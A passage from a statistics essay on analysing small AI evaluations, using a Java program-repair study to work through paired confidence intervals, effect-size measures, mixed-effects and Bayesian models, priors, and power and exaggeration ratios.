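Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 15.5 points, so the interval runs from −3.5 to +27.5. On this calculation, "human" feedback might even be slightly better.

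Both kinds of feedback were tested on the same 50 programs, so the interval can be paired. Each program scores +1 if only simple feedback led to a repair, −1 if only "human" feedback did, and 0 if the outcome was the same. Six programs score +1 and 44 score 0. The average score is 6/50 = 0.12, which equals the difference in repair rates. The average of the squared scores is also 0.12, because squaring changes neither 1 nor 0. The variance of the scores is therefore 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.1056, the standard error is √(0.1056/50) = 0.046, and the margin is 9 points. The paired interval runs from 3 to 21 points.

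In general, if b cases favour one condition, c favour the other and n is the number of all cases,

difference = (b − c)/n, standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The paired interval is narrower because some programs are easy and others hard, whatever the feedback. Comparing each program with itself removes that variation, which widens the unpaired interval.

The formula is still a little too confident here. No program favoured "human" feedback, and the calculation takes that zero at face value, although another 50 programs might well include one or two. Alan Agresti and Yongyi Min suggested a simple fix in 2005, which is to add half a case to each of the four possible outcomes before computing anything:

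| Outcome | Observed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired under both | 37 | 37.5 |
| Simple only | 6 | 6.5 |
| "Human" only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failed under both | 7 | 7.5 |
| Total | 50 | 52 |

The adjusted difference is (6.5 − 0.5)/52 = 0.115. The standard error is √(7 − 36/52)/52 = 0.048, and the margin is 9.5 points. That gives an interval from 2 to 21 points. In practical terms, switching from "human" to simple feedback might gain one extra repair in every five programs, or one in every 48. (How close such formulas come to 95% coverage with a few dozen cases is a separate question.)

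The same method gives intervals for all six comparisons in the Java data, using the splits reconstructed from the published statistics. Unlike the p-values, the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Errors | Comparison | Split | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Simple vs "human" | 6–0 | 12 | 2 to 21 | 0.094 |
| Logical | Test vs "human" | 5–1 | 8 | −2 to 17 | 0.44 |
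| Logical | Simple vs test | 2–0 | 4 | −3 to 10 | 0.5 |
| Compilation | Compiler vs "human" | 8–0 | 16 | 5 to 26 | 0.023 |
| Compilation | Simple vs "human" | 7–0 | 14 | 3 to 23 | 0.031 |
| Compilation | Compiler vs simple | 2–1 | 2 | −6 to 9 | 1 |

As with Ray and Goyal's two message formats, a non-significant result does not rule out a real difference. The data on logical errors are compatible with a 10-point advantage for simple feedback over test feedback.

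Berner and Amrhein describe a 95% interval as the set of all differences that a test would not reject at the 0.05 level, and they prefer the name "compatibility interval". *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* adds that values near the estimate are more compatible with the data than values near the ends, and that values just outside the interval are hardly less compatible than those just inside. For example, testing possible true differences between simple and "human" feedback with the adjusted figures above gives a p-value of 0.75 for a difference of 10 points, 0.18 for 5 points, 0.08 for 20 points and 0.017 for zero. A 20-point advantage for simple feedback therefore fits the data better than no difference.

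### What those who keep tests reply

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, has often defended significance tests, including on her blog, Error Statistics. A 2022 post there, *D. Lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors*, points out that Jerzy Neyman developed confidence intervals alongside tests and that the two are mathematically linked. An interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a significant result. *There is life beyond the statistical significance*, which favors moving away from significance, also warns that checking only whether an interval contains zero brings back the same problem. Reporting an interval is therefore an improvement only if readers look at both ends of it.

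The problem of multiple comparisons also applies to intervals. With three comparisons in a family, the simplest correction gives each interval a coverage of 98.3% instead of 95%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The interval for simple against "human" feedback then runs from almost exactly zero to 23 points, which matches the adjusted p-value of 0.094 fairly well. Mayo (2019), in *P‐value thresholds*, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* rule for researchers who have not planned a correction for their secondary results. They may report estimates with intervals but no p-values, and must warn that the intervals are unadjusted and the conclusions may not be reproducible.

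Gelman, who favours estimation, raises a related objection in the discussion below his 2019 post. He simulated 100 rolls of a fair die and got 24 ones and only 9 twos. Among the rolls that landed on either of those faces, the 95% interval for the share of ones is 57% to 88%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The interval is misleading because he chose the faces after seeing the results. The gap between simple and "human" feedback is likewise the widest of the three on logical errors, so a reader who has seen only that gap should expect the true gap to be smaller.

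For her main argument against dropping thresholds, Mayo quotes the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who imagines eager investigators with a p-value of 0.09. To meet a threshold, they must either manipulate their analysis or openly stretch their interpretation, but without one they can present the result as an important signal. Lalonde and colleagues were in almost this position and declined to call simple feedback superior. Mayo wants researchers to set a threshold in advance for each test, rather than use 0.05 out of habit, and to report the actual p-value as well.

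In 2019, an editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals, with Wasserstein as lead author, asked researchers to stop using the words "statistically significant". To address concerns that people might mistake the editorial for official policy, the association's president set up a task force that included Yoav Benjamini. Its report, the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021), concludes that researchers should not abandon p-values and significance tests. It also says that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required" and that researchers should base them on the study's goals and the consequences of wrong decisions.

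The psychologist Daniël Lakens read all 43 articles in the journal issue that the editorial introduced. In *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05* (2024), he reports that the most common proposal was still a yes/no test, but against a range of values instead of zero. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter to them. If the whole interval lies above that difference, they can claim a meaningful effect, and if it lies entirely between that difference and its negative, they can claim that any difference is too small to matter.

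If 5 points is the smallest difference worth acting on, none of the six Java intervals supports either claim. The comparison of compiler messages with "human" feedback comes closest, with a lower end of 4.9 points. I think this is the most useful form of the reply, because readers of a small study should be asking whether the difference is large enough to act on. It requires deciding which effect sizes matter, and Lakens says that few fields have done that work.

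In 2019, McShane, Gelman and others proposed abandoning statistical significance and basing decisions on a model of how large the effects are. Lakens thinks this still amounts to a yes/no claim with some critical value. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, rejects that reading and recommends "cost-benefit analysis accounting for experimental uncertainty". In a comment on Lakens's post, he adds that a decision based on expected costs and benefits uses no threshold that depends on the data alone.

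In the Java study, costs matter more than p-values. In Lalonde and colleagues' experiment on the wording of the instructions, asking the model to reason step by step led to 42 repairs instead of 43 and more than doubled the cost. Leaving out the line telling the model it was a repair assistant led to 44 repairs and cost slightly less. None of the differences was significant, but someone who has to pick a wording has no reason to pay for the step-by-step version. Similarly, a "human" comment takes an extra call to the model, so it would have to produce more repairs than simple feedback to be worth using. The interval includes almost no values where it does, so the decision is the same whether the p-value is 0.031 or 0.094.

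Other researchers have questions that a test answers better. *The Practical Alternative to the p Value* criticizes statisticians for the "statistician's fallacy" of declaring what researchers really want to know. If a theory predicts that the format of a message has no effect at all, it is reasonable to ask first whether the data contradict the theory.

The dispute was still going on in 2026. Matthews (2026) looked back over the ten years since the association's statement. He had reported after one year that it had drawn wide coverage but had no obvious effect on practice, partly because it concentrated on what researchers should not do. Carlin (2026), in *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*, was still asking in August what needed to change. None of the replies is a reason to leave the interval out of a study of a few dozen cases, but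 they are reasons to say how many comparisons the researchers made, which of them they planned, and what size of difference would matter.

### Six measures of one difference

So far the effect size has been the *difference in rates*, which is 12 points for simple against "human" feedback. Papers also use several other measures, which can give very different values for the same 50 programs.

The *ratio of discordant counts* divides the number of cases that favour one condition by the number that favour the other. For test against "human" feedback it is 5/1 = 5. For simple against "human" feedback it is 6/0, which is undefined. Adding half a case to each count gives 6.5/0.5 = 13, but that result depends mostly on the added half. An interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. If simple feedback wins a share s of all discordant cases in the long run, the chance that it wins six out of six is s⁶,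 which falls to 2.5% when s is 0.54. The 95% interval for s therefore runs from 54% to 100%, which corresponds to ratios from 1.2 upwards.

*Cohen's h*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, converts each rate to an angle before subtracting:

h = 2 × arcsin √0.86 − 2 × arcsin √0.74 = 2.375 − 2.071 = 0.30.

Rates close to 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%, so the same gap is easier to detect there and gives a larger h. An improvement from 50% to 62% gives h = 0.24, while one from 86% to 98% gives 0.48.

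*Cliff's delta* starts from a different idea. Take one result at random from each condition. Delta is the chance that the first is better minus the chance that the second is better. It was designed for scores that can be ranked, such as survey answers. On pass/fail data, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the first result is better only if it is a success and the other a failure, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂). The reverse has probability (1 − p₁)p₂. Subtracting gives

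p₁ − p₁p₂ − p₂ + p₁p₂ = p₁ − p₂.

On pass/fail data, Cliff's delta equals the difference in pass rates. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a result under simple feedback with one under "human" feedback. Simple feedback wins 43 × 13 = 559 of these pairs, loses 7 × 37 = 259 and ties the other 1,682. Delta is therefore (559 − 259)/2,500 = 0.12, which is also the difference between the pass rates, 43/50 − 37/50.

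The *Vargha–Delaney A12* uses the same random pairs but counts each tie as half a win, so it equals (delta + 1)/2. Here it is 0.56, and 0.5 would mean no difference.

The *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation* is the effect size for Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. It is the difference between the larger and smaller rank sums, divided by their total. For simple versus "human" feedback, the rank sums are 21 and 0, so the correlation is 1.0, the highest possible value. On pass/fail data, it reduces to (b − c)/(b + c).

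| Measure | Simple vs "human" (6–0) | Test vs "human" (5–1) | Simple vs test (2–0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 12 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| Ratio of discordant counts | undefined | 5 | undefined |
| Cohen's h | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Vargha–Delaney A12 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The last row ranks the comparisons differently from all the defined values above it. Simple against test feedback has the smallest difference in rates, two programs out of 50, but has the maximum correlation.

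The two measures differ because Cliff's delta divides the net number of wins by all the cases, while the rank-biserial correlation divides it by the discordant cases only. Cliff's delta therefore equals the correlation multiplied by the share of cases that are discordant, which here is 1.0 × 6/50 = 0.12. The difference in rates (or Cliff's delta) shows how many more repairs you would get by switching. The correlation shows how consistently the outcome changes in the same direction when the choice of feedback changes it.

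Both measures have a weakness in small studies. The difference in rates depends on which cases the researchers happened to include. If Lalonde and colleagues had left out 30 of the 37 programs that the model repaired under both simple and "human" feedback, the same six discordant programs would have produced a difference of 30 points instead of 12. The correlation would still be 1.0, but it is 1.0 whenever all the discordant cases favor the same side, whether there is one such case or a hundred. With six, its interval runs from about 0.08 to 1.0 by the calculation above. A paper that reported "rank-biserial correlation = 1.0" without that interval, or at least the 6–0 split, would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

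### The labels "negligible", "small" and "large"

Many papers describe an effect size with a word. For Cliff's delta, the usual cut-offs come from a 2006 paper on student surveys by Jeanine Romano and colleagues. A value below 0.147 is negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything above that large. On this scale the 12-point gain from simple feedback is "negligible", although the feedback cut failed repairs from 13 to 7.

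Romano's cut-offs for Cliff's delta are a poor fit for pass/fail data. They match Cohen's figures for how little two bell curves overlap when their centres are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations apart, the distances he called small, medium and large. Cliff's delta for those curves is actually 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs for A12 (0.56, 0.64 and 0.71) correspond to these lower values, so an A12 of 0.56 just reaches "small" on their scale, while the equivalent delta of 0.12 is "negligible" on Romano's. A Cohen's h of 0.30 is also "small", and a correlation of 1.0 is "large" on any scale.

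These labels also don't account for how much room there was for improvement. A model that already repairs 86% of its programs can gain at most 14 points, so even a perfect score would count as a "negligible" improvement on Romano's scale. In Ray and Goyal's text-adventure games, detailed feedback raised one model's wins from 14 to 36 out of 50, a delta of 0.44, which counts only as "medium".

With graded scores, Cliff's delta does measure something other than the difference in averages, and the choice between a paired and an unpaired measure still matters. In the eight invented scores from the Wilcoxon example, condition B is ahead by an average of 3.4 points out of 20. The unpaired measure, Cliff's delta, is 0.55, and the paired measure, the rank-biserial correlation, is 0.93.

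Recent work on language models involves the same choice with *Cohen's d*, which divides a difference in averages by a standard deviation. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of contractions. For most features, d uses the standard deviation of the texts, to allow comparison with earlier studies. For three, it uses the standard deviation of the changes within each story, because the change in the individual text was the point of interest. Both choices are reasonable, and van Nuenen states them openly, but the two kinds of d are not on the same scale. On the Java data, the first gives 0.30 and the second 0.37. The gap can be much larger when each text's score before rewriting closely predicts its score afterwards, so the same cut-offs for "large" can't be used for both.

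A percentage can be as hard to interpret as a label if the reader doesn't know what it is a percentage of. In *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*, Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had a model write training comments from videos of operations. When they also gave it a structured description of the instrument, action and tissue, its average rating rose from 2.17 to 2.44 on a five-point scale, a reported gain of 12.4%. The share of comments that reached the acceptable level doubled, from 21% to 42%. Both figures describe the same improvement, but the second is much easier for a surgeon to use.

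For pass/fail results, the best main figure is the difference in percentage points with its paired interval, because readers can understand it without a table of cut-offs. The four counts belong next to it: 37 repaired under both kinds of feedback, six under simple feedback only, none under "human" feedback only, and seven under neither. The counts fit on one line, and readers can use them to compute an exact test or any other measure they prefer here.

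## The case for one statistical model of all the data

The counts 37, 6, 0 and 7 summarize one AI model under two kinds of feedback. Most studies include several AI models, and an analyst who computes a separate test or interval for each one ignores relevant data from the others. The other models' gains are evidence about how much the feedback usually helps, and their failures are evidence about which cases are hard. Some analysts therefore fit one statistical model to the results of every AI model on every case. They call it a *mixed-effects*, *multilevel* or *hierarchical* model, and here the three names mean the same thing.

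In the control-software study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the seven AI models gained an average of 18 points from the full test report, but no single model's gain was large enough for the study's design to detect. A sensible first guess for an eighth model's gain would be that average, not zero. A mixed model likewise uses the average to help estimate the gain of each of the seven.

### The equation, term by term

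Suppose several models try the same cases under two conditions, a bare "the code is wrong" and a full test report. For model j on case i, the *logistic mixed model* is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + uᵢ + vⱼ + (β + δⱼ) × x

- p is the probability that model j solves case i.
- log(p / (1 − p)) is the *log-odds*, with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Adding terms on this scale can never produce a probability above 100%.
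- α is the baseline: the log-odds for an average model on an average case with the bare message.
- uᵢ is how much easier case i is than the average case. It is negative for a hard case.
- vⱼ is how much better model j is than the average model.
- x is 0 for the bare message and 1 for the test report.
- β is the average effect of the test report across models.
- δⱼ is model j's own departure from that average. If β is 0.8 and δⱼ is −0.3, the report raises this model's log-odds by 0.5.

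The analyst also assumes that the uᵢ, the vⱼ and the δⱼ each come from a normal distribution with mean zero, with standard deviations σᵤ, σᵥ and τ respectively. τ measures how much the true effect of the report varies between models.

Suppose α = −0.3, a model has vⱼ = 0.5, and the effect is 0.5, as in the last item. On an easy case with uᵢ = 1.2, the log-odds rise from 1.4 to 1.9 and the success probability from 80% to 87%. On a hard case with uᵢ = −1.1, the log-odds rise from −0.9 to −0.4 and the probability from 29% to 40%. The same effect on the log-odds scale adds 7 points on the easy case and 11 on the hard one, so a model with a success rate near 100% can benefit as much as a weak one on that scale and still gain fewer points.

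The term uᵢ does the work of pairing, because it is the same under both conditions.

The equation leaves out how much each case responds to the condition, which often matters. Without that term, if the test report reveals the answer to one program, the analyst counts five models' gains on that program as five separate pieces of evidence, and the interval for β is too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding such terms where the effect may vary, unless the fitting software then fails to converge. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across 54 languages, omits its three-way term because each combination of model, benchmark and language has only one observation, so the term can't be separated from noise. A feedback study with one run per model, case and condition can't estimate its three-way term for the same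 reason.

### Why the estimates move towards each other

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes two extreme ways to estimate group effects. *No pooling* estimates each group's effect from its own data alone, and *complete pooling* gives every group the same effect. A mixed model uses *partial pooling*, a compromise between the two, and simple algebra gives the amount of pooling.

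Let y be the effect observed for one model, with standard error s. Let m be the average effect over all models, and τ the spread of the true effects around it. There are then two estimates of this model's true effect: y, which is typically off by s, and m, which is typically off by τ. The best way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error:

estimate = (y/s² + m/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

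Multiplying top and bottom by s²τ² gives

estimate = m + w × (y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The observed effects vary between models with variance τ² + s², where τ² comes from differences in the true effects and s² from noise. The weight w is the share of that variance due to true differences, τ²/(τ² + s²). Each model's estimate is the average plus w times the difference between its observed effect and the average. If τ is 0, every estimate equals the average, and if τ is much larger than s, each estimate is close to the model's observed effect.

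Suppose five models gain +20, +12, +4, 0 and −8 points from the test report, each with a standard error of 8 points, about what 50 cases with 16 discordant ones produce. Suppose also that τ is 5 points. The average gain is 5.6 points, and the weight is 25/(25 + 64) = 0.28.

| Model | Observed effect (points) | Partially pooled effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +9.6 |
| B | +12 | +7.4 |
| C | +4 | +5.2 |
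| D | 0 | +4.0 |
| E | −8 | +1.8 |

Model E's own data are only weak evidence that the test report harms it, though a paper that analysed the models separately might claim that it does. The 95% interval runs from −24 to +8 points, and if every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true effect is negative is 84%. After partial pooling, the estimate is slightly positive, the interval runs from −8 to +12, and the chance of harm falls to 37%. The estimate changes because the analysis now includes the other four models, which did not get worse, and because the lowest of five noisy results is usually low partly by bad luck. Model A's estimate of +20 halves for the same reason.

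The same thing happens in a well-known real data set from eight US high schools that each tested a coaching programme for the SAT, a college entrance exam. In one school the coached students did 3 points worse, with a standard error of 16, but the pooled estimate for that school is a 6-point gain. The estimate for the school with the largest gain drops from 28 points to 11.

Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling makes corrections such as Holm's mostly unnecessary. A correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens the intervals, whereas pooling moves the estimates closer together. They simulated 1,000 studies of eight schools whose true effects had a standard deviation of 5, and compared every pair of schools. Separate analyses found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel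 model, 5% of the studies had a significant difference, and 89% of those differences had the right sign.

These results are strong, but the simulated effects came from a bell curve, exactly as the multilevel model assumes. The gain in reliability also came from finding far fewer significant differences, in only 0.5% of pairs after pooling compared with 7% before.

### Three groups of advocates

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *HiBayES*, a software package for this kind of analysis (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. The approach is *Bayesian*, meaning that the analyst states a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and the software combines it with the data to produce a *posterior*, an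 updated range.

They demonstrate it with three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with success rates of 47% and 84%. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two rates. In the second, they compare that model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and find the same two differences that ordinary t-tests find. In the third, four models attempt GAIA, a set of 165 multi-step tasks, with different amounts of reasoning. Extra reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks. The models tended to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so an equation that gave each task its own success rate fitted better.

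None of these examples tests the claim about fewer than 20 data points. The GAIA data, which Luettgau and colleagues describe as scarce, have ten repeats per task but 11,650 results in total. No example has a known right answer for checking the accuracy of the intervals. The claim rests on the general argument for partial pooling, which is reasonable but is not evidence about a study with five models and 30 cases.

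One of their rules is wrong for small studies. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower posterior interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Two models that each solve two of three cases would have identical, very wide intervals, so they would count as equivalent under this rule on almost no evidence.

The US standards agency, NIST, made its case in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two things that a success rate might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on exactly these questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. For the Java repairs, the first concerns those 50 programs, and the second concerns other programs damaged in the same way. Generalized accuracy is more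 uncertain because the choice of questions adds its own variation, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues compared methods on simulated data and on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Mixed models gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The mixed models also showed patterns that total scores don't show. The AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about reading small tables and on questions about judging logical arguments. But a model tended to consistently pass or consistently fail a given table question, while its answers to a given logic question varied more. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, says that mixed models need more assumptions than averages do but provide some means of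 checking them.

A 2024 paper from Anthropic gave the usual advice on error bars, which is to use standard errors based on large-sample formulas. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (2025), Max Kuhn and Simon Couch of the statistical software company Posit call this "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because statistical models that handle repeated, unequally difficult questions have existed for decades. In their example, three AI models answered 25 programming questions three times each, and each answer was marked incorrect, partially correct or correct. Kuhn and Couch fitted a mixed model with a term for each question. The test for any difference among the three AI models gave p = 0.27, and Claude 4 Sonnet's advantage over GPT 4.1 had p = 0.16.

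They then fitted a Bayesian version and reported a 92.3% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better than GPT 4.1, which they find much easier to understand than a confidence interval. It is easier to understand, but it adds no evidence, since one minus half the unrounded p-value of 0.156 is already 92.2%. The two fits agree because their code sets no prior that pulls the difference between the models towards zero. Without such a prior, nothing corrects for picking the largest of three possible comparisons either. Many readers will take 92% as near-certainty and p = 0.16 as a failed test, although both come from the same 225 answers.

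### Five models give a poor estimate of τ

The worked example assumed a τ of 5 points. In a real study the analyst has to estimate τ, and five models are too few to do so precisely. The five observed effects have a variance of 116.8. Noise alone would contribute 8² = 64, which leaves 52.8 for real differences between models, so the simplest estimate of τ is √52.8 = 7.3 points. But if the models didn't differ at all, noise would produce a variance at least this large in 12% of studies. A 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to 30 points.

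Every value in that range leads to a different conclusion about model E:

| Assumed τ (points) | Estimate for A (observed +20) | Estimate for E (observed −8) | Chance that the report harms E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.6 | +5.6 | 6% |
| 5 | +9.6 | +1.8 | 37% |
| 7.3 | +12.1 | −0.5 | 54% |
| 10 | +14.4 | −2.7 | 66% |
| 30 | +19.0 | −7.1 | 82% |

A Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. This accounts for uncertainty about τ, but the prior then strongly affects which values are plausible. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows this with the eight schools. A flat prior, which treats all values of τ alike, works well with all eight. With only the first three, it left a long tail of implausibly large values, and so too little pooling. A prior that gently discourages large values removed most of that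 tail. He recommends the flat prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. He also warns against a prior that was then popular as "noninformative", because it forced τ close to zero almost regardless of the data. By the time of a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, his default had changed to a half bell curve with a scale of 1. Thurston (2021), in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, calls the subject "active, and sometimes contentious".

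More cases don't solve the problem, because τ describes variation between models and each model contributes only one effect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had this problem despite having 29,923 results from nine benchmarks. They asked whether models rank in the same order under different *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. This is the same kind of question as whether feedback helps all models equally. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Even on one with 300 tasks, the estimated agreement was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They note that priors can produce an estimate where data are sparse but can't replace the missing data.

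The models may not belong to one population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses bell curves for the effects of questions and prompts but not of models, because researchers choose models on purpose and usually don't want to generalize to others. *DEPART* gives each of its seven models its own slope for one property of the languages and uses a shared bell curve for those slopes, because separate slopes would be less stable with so little data. Both choices are defensible, but pooling is riskiest in a set like García-Carrasco and colleagues', where five of the seven models are from the Qwen family. Partial pooling would pull the estimate for OpenAI's gpt-5.4 towards an average that mostly describes much smaller Qwen models. Gelman and colleagues suggest adding a predictor, which here could be model size, so that each estimate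 moves towards the value expected for a model of its size.

Five models are more useful for estimating the average effect β than for estimating each model's departure from it. In the worked example, the estimate of β is 5.6 points. If the models' errors are independent, its standard error is about 4 points, half that of any single model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested. That advice seems right for the individual departures.

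### What a prior does to six discordant programs

The 50 Java repairs come from a single AI model, so there are no other models to pool with. The equation still applies without vⱼ and δⱼ, and it shows how much a prior can matter in a small study.

Let β be the advantage of simple over "human" feedback on the log-odds scale. A discordant program then favours simple feedback with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), and all six do so with that probability raised to the sixth power. This result keeps rising as β grows, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Standard software that uses no prior will stop at a very large value of β or report an error.

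A prior centred on zero keeps the estimate finite, but how far it pulls depends on its standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the prior for β | Largest plausible rise from a 50% success rate | Estimated odds ratio | Chance that simple feedback is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | to 73% | 1.7 | 10% |
| 1 | to 88% | 3.9 | 2.4% |
| 2 | to 98% | 13 | 0.5% |

The odds ratio is the factor by which simple feedback multiplies the odds of a repair. The 6–0 split is compatible with a modest advantage or an enormous one, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Even the widest of the three priors builds in an assumption, that changing one message could plausibly take a model from succeeding at half its repairs to succeeding at nearly all of them. I would use a prior standard deviation of 1 or less and report the results from the other priors beside it.

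Priors that look harmless can be very strong. When Luettgau and colleagues compared two models, their prior put the spread between models almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. They had more than 8,000 answers per model, which was enough data to override the prior. With 50 cases per model, the same prior would pull the estimates close together regardless of the results.

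Cases are easier to handle, because even a small study has dozens of them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, pools results across a test's questions to decide when an evaluation has enough data. His default prior for the spread between questions is much looser, with an average of 1 on the log-odds scale.

### Can a reader check the fit?

A reader can check a 6–0 split by hand. A mixed model requires software, several modelling choices and a fitting method based on random sampling, which may fail without any obvious sign in the final table. Luettgau and colleagues list checks that an analyst should run, such as starting the sampler from several points and confirming that the runs agree. These checks can show that the software fitted the model correctly, but not that the model describes the data well.

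Advocates have three replies. One is to publish the code and data, as Hardy and colleagues do. A second is to fit the equation in several ways and show how much the answer changes. Hardy and colleagues changed the priors and refitted the data with each benchmark left out in turn. A third is to choose between fits by how well they predict left-out results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compares beginners who had AI help with beginners who had only the internet, includes fits with and without pooling across its five tasks and uses the pooled one because it predicted better. With a few dozen cases, such a comparison may not distinguish the candidates clearly, but it still gives readers both answers.

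The best argument for pooling is that it can better predict how models rank on new data. Hardy and colleagues ranked AI models using their fitted statistical model, then compared the ranking with scores on four benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple averages. The pooled ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

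A report can also address distrust of the pooling by printing the raw counts beside the estimates. Five models with four counts each need a table of 20 numbers, which lets readers run the exact test or compute an interval for each model. If partial pooling turned a −8 into a +1.8, the report should give both numbers, along with the estimate of τ and its interval. Later researchers will want to check Model E's observed result. If four times as many cases produced the same five effects, its estimate with τ = 5 would be −2.7 instead of +1.8.

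## The case for more data before any test

Partial pooling makes better use of scarce data, but a fourth group of analysts argues that no method can settle a small difference between two conditions from a few dozen cases. They therefore recommend that researchers work out how many cases they need, and collect them, before computing any test.

Card, Henderson and colleagues made this argument for language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They found that experiments with too little power were widespread in the field, and that researchers paid little attention to the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites their analysis of GLUE, a standard language benchmark, and warns that many published comparisons can't support the rankings in their tables. It recommends a power analysis before commissioning an evaluation.

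### Ten discordant cases

Suppose that ten of a study's 50 cases are discordant, and that in the long run condition B wins four discordant cases for every one that A wins. B then leads by six cases on average, or 12 points, which is also the gap between simple and "human" feedback in the Java repairs. With ten discordant cases the exact test needs a split of 9–1 or 10–0, because 8–2 gives p = 0.109. Each discordant case favours B with probability 0.8, so the chances of the two significant splits are

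10–0: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

9–1: 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.268

With ten discordant cases and a true advantage of four to one, the probabilities of the two significant results, 9–1 and 10–0, add up to 0.376. The power is therefore about 38%, and about five studies in eight would miss the advantage. If each of the 50 cases has a 20% chance of being discordant, so that the number varies around ten, the average power is 36%. Correcting for several tests lowers the power further. If this comparison has the lowest p-value in a family of three, only 10–0 is significant under Holm's method, and the power falls to 11%.

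The exact test needs 20 discordant cases to reach 80% power for a four-to-one advantage, and with 20, a 15–5 split is statistically significant. If a fifth of all cases are discordant, getting 20 takes about 100 cases.

### Why significant results come out too large

The 38% of studies that do reach significance overstate B's lead. The true lead is six cases, but a 9–1 split gives B a lead of eight and a 10–0 split gives it a lead of ten. Weighted by how often each split occurs, the average lead in a significant study is 8.6 cases, or 1.4 times the true lead. In percentage points, every significant study reports a gain of 16 or 20 instead of the correct 12.

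Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overstatement the *exaggeration ratio*, or *Type M* (magnitude) *error*. It is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A *Type S error* is a significant result with the wrong sign. Both depend heavily on the size of the true advantage. The table below gives exact figures for ten discordant cases out of 50.

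| True advantage among discordant cases | True difference (points) | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 5% | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| 2 to 1 | 7 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 12 | 38% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 9 to 1 | 16 | 74% | 1.1 | under 0.01% |

For estimates that follow a bell curve, Gelman and Carlin find that statistically significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect when power is below 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem below 10%. At 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12% on average.

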